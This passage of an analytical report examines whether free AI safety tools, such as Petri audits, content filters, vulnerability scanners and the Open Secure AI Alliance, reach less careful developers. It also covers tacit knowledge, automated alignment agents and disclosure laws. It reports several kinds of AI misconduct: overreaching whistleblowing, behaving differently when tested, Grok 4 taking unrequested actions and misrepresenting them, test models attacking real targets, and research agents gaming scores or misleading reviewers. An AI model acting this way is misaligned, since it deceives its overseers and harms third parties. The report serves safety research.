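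1. A researcher writes a "seed instruction", a description in ordinary language of a situation to test. For example, the model might work for a company and find evidence of wrongdoing in its files.
2. A language model called the auditor plans the test and plays the people and software that the target model deals with.
3. The target model responds over many turns.
4. Another model, the judge, scores the transcript for traits such as deception, flattery and attempts to avoid being shut down.
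5. The researcher reads the most worrying transcripts.

Anthropic says that testing an idea this way takes only minutes of hands-on work. In these tests, some models tried to report their employer even for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two remedies, a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages and more realistic seed instructions. Together they produced a median 47% drop in how often Claude models showed awareness of being tested. Anthropic mainly measured cases where the model mentioned the test in its reasoning, so it has little evidence about models that notice the test but don't mention it.

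Meta's Llama Guard is a free filter that takes a user's message, with or without the model's reply, and returns either "safe" or "unsafe". According to Mozilla.ai's guide *Llama Guard*, an unsafe result comes with codes for the hazards found, from a list of 14 that includes violent crimes and abuse of code-running tools. The newest version also classifies images, according to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*.

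OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a more flexible filter. The developer gives it a written policy and the content to judge, and it returns a verdict with its reasoning, so a company can change its rules without retraining the filter. OpenAI acknowledges that a filter trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate, and that this kind of reasoning is slow and needs a lot of computing. In some recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing on safety reasoning with a similar internal tool. Developers can download gpt-oss-safeguard for free, but they still have to pay for the computing to run it.

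Vulnerability scanners run known attacks against a model, or against the software around it, and report which succeed. Nvidia's garak checks for data leaks, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that the model reads). Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, built its 0DIN scanner on garak. According to Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*, the free edition includes 179 attacks from the community and six from its bug bounty programme, which pays people who find flaws. The scanner reports the share of attacks that succeeded, a breakdown by type and a comparison with leading models. Paying customers get nearly 500 attacks that are not yet public.

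The Chinese technology company Tencent offers AI-Infra-Guard, which mainly checks the software around a model. It identifies the programs that run the model and checks them against more than 1,600 published security flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Hottest cybersecurity open-source tools of the month* (2026). It also inspects the tools that agents use and tries to jailbreak the model.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

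The largest joint effort to share such tools is the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chip maker Nvidia launched on 27 July 2026 with companies including Microsoft, Cisco, IBM and Hugging Face. The launch came days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Raj's *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir* listed 37 founding members. By 4 August the alliance had more than 120, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, now runs the alliance.

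The Open Secure AI Alliance's first proposal was the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a set of guidelines for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents. Organisations would report incidents and near misses in confidence. The alliance would analyse them, warn anyone affected, look for recurring failures and publish recommendations. The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presents SAFE as a request for public comment.

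Members also contributed software. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists more than 20 tools, including:

- OpenShell, from Nvidia, which restricts what an agent can see and do
- Cedar, from Amazon, a language for writing rules about what an agent may do
- PyRIT, from Microsoft, which automates attacks on a model to find its weaknesses
- Agentic AI Detection and Response, from Uber, which reconstructs the steps an agent took so that security staff can spot threats
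- Shieldstral, from the French developer Mistral, a filter for unsafe content

Most of the tools protect a company from its own agents or help it find flaws in its software. They would be less useful to a developer that wants to know whether a new model has dangerous aims. Some, such as PyRIT, were available before the alliance existed. Campus Technology's *Tech Industry Leaders Launch Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) noted that a week after the launch, the alliance had not announced an integrated platform or a release schedule.

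Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had still not joined the alliance in October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said hundreds of companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them, and that there were some organisations "you may not want to be part of this". Vetting could keep out attackers but also exclude some of the least careful developers.

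The updated partner list in NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* includes Mistral, the Canadian developer Cohere and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on it. Yet the alliance's main argument for open models relies on a Chinese one, Z.ai's GLM 5.2. Hugging Face used it to examine more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions when safeguards on closed models blocked the company's analysis of the attack.

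SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, formerly called xAI, is the most interesting member for this strategy because it has had a poor safety record. But its listed contributions were a coding agent, Grok Build, and a plan to release the parameters of its Grok models. Those are products, and joining an alliance doesn't show that a company runs any of the safety tools the other members have shared.

### From downloads to decisions

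A developer might only download a safety tool, might also run it, or might go on to change a decision because of the result. Only a changed decision makes anyone safer, but downloads are the easiest to count.

Inspect was downloaded 1,939,719 times in one month around September 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' software statistics page *inspect-ai*. The number of users must be far smaller, because automated systems often download a package again each time they run. By then, only 192 accounts had reported a problem or made a request on the project's page, and 155 had proposed changes to its code.

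The filters have much lower counts. In June 2026, the Hugging Face page for OpenAI's smaller model, *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, showed 59,013 downloads over a month. In August, the page for the larger model, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, showed 5,595. The two months aren't strictly comparable, but a tenfold gap fits the idea that running costs matter even when a tool is free, since the larger model takes up a whole high-end processor. The smaller model also had about 8,200 downloads through LM Studio, an application for running models on a personal computer. These counts don't show who downloaded the tools or whether they used them.

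The evidence is better for some organisations that run the tools. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK institute made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. METR built its own testing platform on Inspect. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, abandoned its in-house software after a three-month trial of Inspect, citing "features which would take us months to ...". OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard with the chat platform Discord and three organisations that work on online safety or AI applications.

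These users made the tool, test models professionally, or run services that have to moderate content. The UK AI Security Institute did not name any developer of leading models as a user of Inspect when it released the playbook, although some may use it.

Outsiders can also test a less careful developer's model without the developer's cooperation. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic tested models from several companies in 181 situations, using two auditors and three judges, which gave each model 1,086 sets of scores. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. It took steps nobody had asked for and then misrepresented them when questioned.

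Such comparisons can warn customers and regulators even if the developer ignores them. Anthropic has an interest in the ranking, since its own model came out near the top, but the judges included models from Google and OpenAI. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that other companies will see the results as neutral. It did not report any change by xAI in response.

Evidence that a free tool changed a release is harder to find. Anthropic describes Petri as part of its assessment of each new model but gives no example of a result that delayed or altered one. The UK institute and OpenAI give no such example in their announcements either. The closest is Mozilla's statement that six of its attacks worked on real AI products "before we closed the loop". This suggests that the developers learned of the flaws and may have fixed them, but Mozilla doesn't name the developers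 or say what they did.

Developers seldom explain their release decisions, so their silence is weak evidence that the tools have had no effect. Test results can change a release, as when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI relied on internal tests and already had the staff and systems to run them.

Chinese and European developers appear in this evidence mainly as makers of tools. Tencent, which also develops its own models, and Mistral clearly have staff who can build safety software, but neither release shows that the company tested or filtered its own models with it before launch. The three organisations behind Inspect's playbook, Petri and gpt-oss-safeguard named no Chinese or European model developer as a user when they announced these tools. There is also no evidence here that DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai has run any of the three or changed a release because of one. They could be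 using the tools privately, because anyone can download them without registering. If a developer publishes no system card, outsiders can't tell whether it uses them.

### Why training on human feedback spread

Training on human feedback is a safety measure that most major developers adopted without a law requiring it. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described its modern form in 2017 and used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI later applied the method to InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

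The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and learns to set the scores so that they predict which of two answers people will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. The formula does not refer to safety. The language model learns to produce whatever the raters prefer, and the developer writes the raters' instructions.

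Developers could tell raters to favour the answers customers wanted. This improved the product so much, at so little cost, that even developers indifferent to safety had reason to adopt the method.

But the same method can leave out the safety part. Suppose a developer trains on a combined score:

R = H + λS

Human-feedback training can reward a model both for being helpful and for avoiding harm to others, and the developer chooses how much weight to give to avoiding harm. Meta, for example, scored helpfulness and safety separately when it trained Llama 2 in 2023. A developer that gives no weight to avoiding harm still gets a popular product. The spread of human-feedback training therefore shows that less careful developers will adopt a useful technique, but not that they will use it to protect others.

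This suggests that free tools will spread fastest when they find problems that would hurt the developer or its customers. The table's ratings are judgements based on who bears the harm, since nobody has measured the commercial benefit.

| Tool | Problem it addresses | Who mainly bears the harm | Commercial reason to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scanner | Data leaks, break-ins | The developer and its customers | Strong |
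| Filter with the company's own rules | Spam, fake reviews, abuse | The company's users | Strong for online platforms |
| Behaviour audit | Deception of users, flattery | Customers | Moderate, if customers notice |
| Behaviour audit | Power-seeking, avoiding shutdown | Possibly everyone | Weak until something goes wrong |
| Test of weapons knowledge | Help for attackers | Strangers | Very weak |

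The Open Secure AI Alliance fits this pattern. It attracted more than 120 organisations in about a week, and most of its tools help companies protect their own systems. Publicity could also explain some of that interest.

DeepSeek-R1 is an exception to this pattern. It already gave mostly safe answers before Sun, Liu and colleagues trained it further, even though its users gain little from refusals. Basic refusals take very little work to teach and spare a company embarrassing headlines, so a small benefit may be enough reason to teach them. Tests for hidden aims take more work, and a developer that skips them suffers no embarrassment until an accident happens.

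### The careful adopt first

Even where a free tool spreads, the developers that choose it may be those that were already careful, which would make voluntary adoption look more effective than it is. In a hypothetical example, five careful developers each have two serious incidents a year and five careless ones each have ten. If only the careful developers adopt a tool that does nothing, its users will still have 80% fewer incidents than the others.

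The problem also limits how much a good tool can achieve. If a tool halves incidents for whoever uses it, the total falls from 60 to 55, or about 8%, when only the five careful developers adopt it, but would fall to 35, or about 42%, if only the five careless ones did.

Adoption of a free tool does not always lead to new safety work. Inspect saved Apollo Research months of programming, which gave its staff more time for tests, but Apollo was already testing models and would have continued with its own software. A download by a developer that had never tested for dangerous behaviour would matter more, but none of the published figures separates these new testers from existing ones.

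A funder could measure the effect of free help with installing a safety tool by offering it to a group of less careful developers in random order and comparing those that had received the offer with those still waiting. Outsiders could run Petri on both groups' models through public interfaces, so the comparison wouldn't depend on the companies' own reports.

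## Know-how that free tools do not supply

A developer that downloads a free safety tool still needs people who can use it well. Some of that skill is easy to write down and share, but the rest comes from practice. Research on nuclear weapons and on company laboratories suggests that skill learned through practice spreads slowly even when written instructions are available.

### What a blueprint leaves out

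Explicit knowledge is whatever people can put into words, formulas, diagrams or computer files, so anyone can copy it. Tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, is what nobody has fully put into these forms. People usually pass it on by working together, and it can die out if they stop.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, so if designers stopped work and trained no successors, later designers would partly have to reinvent the weapons. The version reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) gives the fullest account of their evidence.

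According to The Independent, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised a colleague not to join Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, because the task would be too easy. An early plan provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on practical problems such as moulding explosives without cracks or bubbles.

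MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories. One designer said newcomers took five years to become useful. Another tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and found he couldn't.

Attempts to copy the bomb were slow too. Soviet physicists had a detailed diagram and description from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took four years to build their version, slightly longer than the original project. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and specialised cameras from Western companies, but lacked skilled staff and still had no bomb in 1991, after about 15 years.

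These histories overstate the difficulty of design, because each country also had to produce uranium or plutonium. The designers also had reason to stress their own judgement, since many opposed a ban on nuclear tests. And later projects benefited from knowing that a bomb was possible and which approaches had worked.

Tacit knowledge probably matters less in AI than in bomb making, because a researcher can send a working program to another laboratory, while a bomb maker has to cast every part again. But a program that worked on one model may not work on the next.

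### Learning from other people's research

A small laboratory may also lack the background to recognise a useful method. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends mainly on what the firm already knows. Students learn a second programming language more easily than a first, for example, and companies that do their own research are better at using other people's.

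A firm that neglects a fast-moving field can become locked out of it. Its staff don't notice important developments, so they see no reason to invest, and catching up becomes more expensive.

Cohen and Levinthal tested part of this theory with 1975–1977 data on 1,719 business units of 318 American firms. If firms do research partly to learn from others, they should spend more on research where outside knowledge is harder to use. Cohen and Levinthal assumed that basic sciences such as physics are harder for a firm to use than applied ones such as metallurgy, because their findings are less tailored to the firm's needs.

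Research managers rated each science's relevance to their industry on a seven-point scale. In one version of the analysis, an extra point for a basic science was associated with research spending about 0.19% of sales higher, while an extra point for an applied science was associated with spending 0.08% of sales lower. This fits the theory, but Cohen and Levinthal did not directly measure how hard the knowledge was to learn.

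If the theory also holds for AI, free safety research helps developers with safety researchers of their own more than it helps laggards.

### Using a published method

A small laboratory that wants to make its model safer with a published training method first has to choose the data. A paper can explain how the researchers made their examples, and a repository can include them, but neither shows which examples suit a different model. For example, rewriting the safety data helped much more with some of Xie and colleagues' datasets than with others. The laboratory also has to decide which harms its own users are likely to cause or suffer.

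Next, the laboratory has to tune the training, for example by choosing how much each step changes the model. Published code usually includes settings that worked for the researchers' model. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an especially thorough form of documentation, in which AI agents wrote up each training method they invented and another model rejected any write-up that omitted a detail needed to repeat the run. But even a complete write-up seldom covers the failed runs, which teach a researcher what to change when training goes wrong.

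The laboratory also has to notice when the model starts refusing harmless requests. A set of harmless test questions is easy to share, but somebody has to think of using it. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues checked for side effects with tests of mathematics, academic knowledge and following instructions. They added a check for excessive refusals only in their experiments on larger models. A laboratory that copied only the checks from the main experiments could easily miss the problem and release an overcautious model.

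Testing a model for dangerous abilities requires drawing out everything it can do. A free test harness runs and scores the tasks, but the tester still has to judge how many attempts and how much help to give the model to best represent what a determined attacker would do. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each hacking task on any one attempt. It will solve about 5% of the tasks with one attempt at each, and about 40% with ten independent attempts, because 1 − 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.40. Better instructions or software tools could raise the figure further.

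Finally, somebody has to interpret borderline results. Scores vary by chance, so a laboratory that runs a test several times and keeps the best result will overestimate the true score. Some of Chen and colleagues' agents did this deliberately, resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

If a safety test finds no problems, the model may be safe or the tester may have done a poor job, and an inexperienced team will find it hard to tell which. Nuclear designers, by contrast, seldom had to argue about whether a test explosion had succeeded.

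### When tests reach the outside world

Even rich developers struggle to run safety tests properly. In 2026, models under test at Anthropic, Meta and Google reached real organisations through misconfigured evaluations. A test of hacking ability tells a model to break into a practice target, so if developers fail to isolate the test, the model can attack a real target instead.

A small laboratory can download the same kind of test but may have no one who knows which network connections to close or what to watch for during the run. The UK AI Security Institute's playbook records some of this knowledge, but readers still have to apply it to their own computers.

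The incidents don't prove that small developers would do worse. Large companies run more tests on more capable models, so they have more chances to make mistakes. A weaker model might never find a gap in a test's isolation. But as capable models become cheaper to build, more laboratories will need to run dangerous tests without the large companies' experience.

### Hiring, outside testers and joint training

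The most direct way to obtain tacit knowledge is to hire people who have it. Britain's atomic bomb project could draw on more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos, and they helped write a manual from memory. The project still took five years, partly because it had fewer resources than the American one and partly because the team's knowledge had gaps. None of them knew how to make the containers for molten plutonium, for example. A researcher who leaves a leading AI company may have similar gaps if colleagues built the testing software or prepared the data.

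New staff also need time to learn how their employer works. Cohen and Levinthal cite evidence of considerable delays before new technical staff become fully effective, especially those who develop products. Even a laboratory that can afford an experienced safety researcher may therefore have to wait for the full benefit.

Outside evaluators can test a finished model without knowing much about the company that made it. But to fix the problems they find, the developer has to integrate their expertise with its other work, and Cohen and Levinthal thought bought-in expertise was less effective when a firm had to do this. Someone at the developer has to understand the evaluator's report and explain it to the people who train the model. Cohen and Levinthal call people in this role gatekeepers, and warn that a few of them may not be enough if their colleagues lack the background to understand their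 explanations.

Joint training could give a whole team that background. For example, a lagging developer's engineers might spend several months with an experienced testing group. A short course would probably achieve less, since psychological research cited by Cohen and Levinthal suggests that people who stop practising a skill before they have learned it properly apply little of it to new problems.

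The hosts might also hold back what they know. The Soviet Union trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers, but the Chinese remembered its weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak", according to MacKenzie. AI companies have a commercial reason to be similarly guarded, because some testing skills also help improve products.

### AI agents that do the research

A laboratory might instead use AI agents to do the skilled work. Chen and colleagues tested this idea in August 2026 with agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, vulnerability to jailbreaks, power-seeking and sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user who is wrong. For each fault, the process was as follows:

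1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five more agents worked in parallel. Each read the survey and the others' results, then proposed a training method.
3. A separate model checked the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one high-end processor.
5. A separate evaluator scored the result, and the agent tried again, for up to 48 hours.

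The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

For example, a model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The researchers combined three to five tests using a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every test to score above zero. They also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general ability.

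For all ten faults, the agents' highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas that covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for six researchers' ideas. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

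This comparison favours the agents because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores for each fault. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest. They also note that researchers at leading companies, with more time and resources, might have produced stronger ideas.

The cost was low. Each agent used about $4 of computing an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the processors used for training. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for eight hours' work.

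The agents turned published research into a working method for a particular model, which is much of what Cohen and Levinthal thought a firm needed its own experts to do. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on the same published approach. When the researchers removed the survey of existing work, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%, though this compares only one run of each kind. Chen and colleagues have published their code and benchmarks, so a laggard with access to a strong enough model could try the same process.

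But people had already done some of the hardest work by choosing and checking the tests. In its earlier experiment with nine copies of Claude, Anthropic similarly provided a server that scored each idea. When Chen and colleagues let the agents work towards only one test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. A laboratory that can't recognise a good test could easily end up with a model that does well only on a bad one.

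It would also have to watch for cheating. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model, but some wrote training data that imitated the tests or tried to mislead the reviewer. The researchers caught these cases by having other models read the agents' reasoning and actions afterwards. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but they warn that an agent that tried harder to hide its cheating could do more damage.

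The method suits faults that researchers already know how to measure. When a fault is rare or unfamiliar, the agents have no target to work towards, and faults that appear only after days of work would make each experiment much slower. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, it raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The trial is the study's best evidence that agents can help align a commercial model. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the scores came from Petri, a tool Anthropic developed and knows well. A laggard would have to run the process and judge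 the results without that experience.

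## Why well-funded developers skip cheap tests and documents

A shortage of skilled staff can explain why a developer tests its model badly, but not why a rich company releases a model without describing tests it has already run. Price is also a poor explanation, because outside tests and documents together cost less than 1% of the budget for a $100 million training run.

### Grades for nine companies

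The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index compares what leading developers test and publish. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators such as outside testing and rewards for people who report flaws. Most of the evidence came from public documents, and five companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts graded the companies, each in the areas they knew best, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades into an overall score, with an A worth 4 and an F worth 0.

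| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Outside tests of its main model before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | B− | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D | None reported |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | D | None reported |
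| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | None reported |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D− | None reported |

The grades for risk assessment depend on what each company published about its main model. The institute looked for tests of five dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research, hiding aims from the developer, and manipulating people. It found no published results on any of the five for DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3.

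xAI published more. Its card for Grok 4.1 had results on biology, chemistry, hacking, deception and flattery, and the results for deception and flattery had got worse. But the card had nothing on AI research, and one expert wrote of "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment. xAI's safety framework also sets thresholds for dangerous abilities without a procedure that links them to release decisions, so a worrying result would not oblige the company to delay a model.

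Some of the missing items would take almost no work to provide. Developers have already written their system prompts, the standing instructions they give a model before each conversation, so publishing them takes minutes. Only Anthropic and xAI had published any of theirs.

xAI also pays outsiders up to $20,000 for reporting serious security flaws, and its staff usually assess a report within about a day. The programme explicitly excludes the behaviour of xAI's models. Extending it to jailbreaks would take some money and expertise, but the company already has the rules, the platform and the payments in place.

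Cost may matter more for human uplift trials, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without an AI system's help. None of the nine companies reported one for the model the institute examined, though Anthropic had run them for Claude Opus 4.6, the previous version of its model. No company reported an independent review of its safety tests either.

These findings cover what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. The institute says it can't reliably separate poor disclosure from poor practice, or check companies' claims. The four companies that didn't answer the survey have the four lowest scores, perhaps partly because they gave the experts less to grade. One of them, xAI, fell from fourth place to seventh, though it knew how to respond because it had answered the survey for the previous edition.

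Chinese companies also work under different rules, which the institute suggests may partly explain why they make few voluntary commitments. They must register their algorithms and assess security before a release, but no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the extreme risks the index covers.

The graders are not neutral either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. Their views could make the grades harsh, but don't affect whether a company published a test.

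Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers of open-weight models, whose customers choose their own safety controls. That could justify releasing a model without a filter, but it is a weaker reason not to test what the model knows about weapons, because customers need that information to choose suitable controls.

### Three releases

By 17 July 2025, xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card. The company said it had tested the model internally but gave no details (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). If xAI had already run the tests, it only had to write them up. It published a card later.

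xAI had been late with its safety framework too. It missed its own deadline of 10 May for a final version, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported from the work of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. It published the framework in August and soon violated it by releasing a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, according to Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*.

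Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026 with a technical report but very little information about safety tests. The report says GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find security flaws in real open-source software. Anthropic used the same test to assess the cybersecurity risk of Claude Opus 4.7, but Z.ai presented its result as a sign of ability. The Future of Life Institute records that Z.ai ran its final safety tests on the version it released, but found no details of them. Z.ai also chose not to commission outside tests, and the Institute records no reason for that decision.

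SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026. It was the company's first model since going public and buying the coding start-up Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Handy AI's *Model Drop* noted that there was still no system card a day later. The Midas Project argued that SpaceXAI might have broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a report on a new model by the time they release it. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #77* covered the complaint but included no reply from the company. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* was online by 17 July.

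### Why a developer might publish nothing

Speed plausibly explains why a card is late, but not why some documents never appear. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI employees worried about the pace of releases and lacked time to finish tests properly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. Outside testing also takes time, and the longest continuous access that OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave an outside tester was between two and three weeks. But a developer can write most of a card while it is still testing. SpaceXAI published a card for its next model, Grok 4.6, by 13 August 2026, a day after the release.

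Developers may also skip documents to protect their secrets. On 29 December 2025, xAI sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In its complaint, quoted by PPC Land, xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, considered the law modest on its face.

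Yet SpaceXAI published a summary of its training data for the EU. *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) dates from 12 August, the day Grok 4.6 went on sale there. It describes the amount of data in very broad ranges, so a company can meet a disclosure rule without revealing much. Secrecy is an even weaker reason for Mistral to skip tests and documents, because anyone can download its models and learn far more from them than from a test result.

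Lawyers might advise a company to publish less, because a written safety plan gives critics something to check. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without extra precautions that OpenAI's own framework required for highly autonomous models. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told his followers that OpenAI seemed to be blaming ambiguous criteria, but that he didn't find them ambiguous (Fortune, 2026). Before the law required a published framework, a company without one could not have faced that complaint.

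Fear of such complaints could explain why companies write vague frameworks. The index's experts found that even the leading companies rarely set numerical thresholds. This fear explains missing documents less well, since Anthropic and OpenAI face heavy legal scrutiny and still publish the most.

Disbelief in the risk could explain why Mistral, whose leaders consistently play it down according to the Future of Life Institute, skips cheap tests and documents. It doesn't explain why xAI skips them, since Musk has warned for years that AI could be catastrophic. It is also a weak explanation for Z.ai, whose chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. No corporate leader at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed. A chief executive can fear superintelligence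 and still think the current model harmless, but the company needs tests to find out whether it is.

Lack of customer demand is the explanation that fits the most cases. SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 without a model card but with detailed claims about its efficiency, including that it used 1.9 million tokens per task, compared with 6.2 million for GPT-5.5. Z.ai published its model's hacking score as an achievement, and xAI pays for reports of security flaws but not of dangerous behaviour. In each case, the company measured or rewarded what buyers care about.

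This evidence is indirect, because nobody has asked these companies' customers what they would pay for. The explanation also does not account for why Anthropic and OpenAI publish more than their customers require. Concerned employees, public attention and the views of the companies' founders probably all contribute.

### Developers that respond to outside pressure

If neither customers nor the company's leaders want a safety test, someone else has to give the company a reason to run it. In that case, lowering the alignment tax may achieve little, according to Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*.

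In the model behind this report's title, a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and it chooses the measures that reduce risk most for each unit of usefulness lost. Researchers can help in the two ways Christiano described, by reducing the alignment tax or by persuading the developer to accept more of it.

The model fits a company that shares the researchers' worries but is in a hurry, perhaps because a dangerous competitor is a year behind. It also fits a company that makes concessions to worried employees, who might threaten to resign and can choose which measures to ask for. In both cases, someone who understands the risk chooses the measures, so the company will probably use a cheaper and better technique.

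It doesn't suit a company that acts only to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. Such a company wants to please them at the lowest cost, and what pleases them may do little for safety.

Suppose a company can monitor its own AI agents for $2 million, which would lower the risk of a disaster by 4 percentage points, or publish a reassuring report for $1 million, which would lower it by half a point. Monitoring removes four times as much risk per dollar, so a company that wanted the most safety for its money would choose it. But a company that wanted to satisfy a regulator who reads reports and can't inspect monitoring would publish the report, even if research cut the price of monitoring to $500,000.

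Redwood Research expects both kinds of situation and thinks pressure from outsiders is plausibly the more important one. For those cases, it suggests judging a safety measure partly by how easily outsiders can understand it, who supports it and whether anyone can verify it. It also favours measures that still work when a company applies them half-heartedly. AI control, which aims to prevent a model from causing serious harm even if its aims are bad, is one candidate because outsiders can test such protections more easily than a model's aims.

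In the post, Shlegeris revises his argument in *Ten people on the inside*. He still thinks a few employees using cheap techniques could reduce the risk, but he now puts less hope in that approach and more in pushing companies to accept larger costs.

The argument rests on reasoning rather than data, but xAI's behavior is consistent with it. The company already had the money, and it produced documents faster once outsiders could demand them. Documents are also the easiest thing for outsiders to check, so a company under pressure might publish a model card based on weak tests.

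### What disclosure laws changed

SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside testers, and to follow their own published frameworks. In July 2025, before the law took effect, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. A year later, it published Grok 4.5's card within nine days of release and Grok 4.6's within about one day.

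The law probably helped, but SpaceXAI had also gone public, which brings more scrutiny from investors, and campaigners had criticised its earlier releases. Three launches are too few to show a lasting change.

The content of the cards improved less clearly. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) reused the refusal test from Grok 4's card, which gives Grok single requests that break xAI's rules and has another model judge whether it refused. Reusing the test makes the two models easier to compare, but the test misses attackers who build up to a harmful request over several messages. The Grok 4.6 card includes a promise to customers never to "silently downgrade intelligence".

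The law has also had some effect on the leading developers' documents. In February 2026, Anthropic published a compliance framework explaining how it will detect and report serious incidents under the Californian and European rules. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to report such incidents to any outside body, although SB 53 already required it to report the most serious ones.

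Mistral signed the EU's whole code of practice and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, while Meta declined to sign. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have taken no public position. Companies that sign commitments have not always kept them. Mistral and Z.ai pledged at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks but had not done so by June 2026. The index's evidence ends before EU enforcement was due to begin in August, so it can't show the effects of enforcement.

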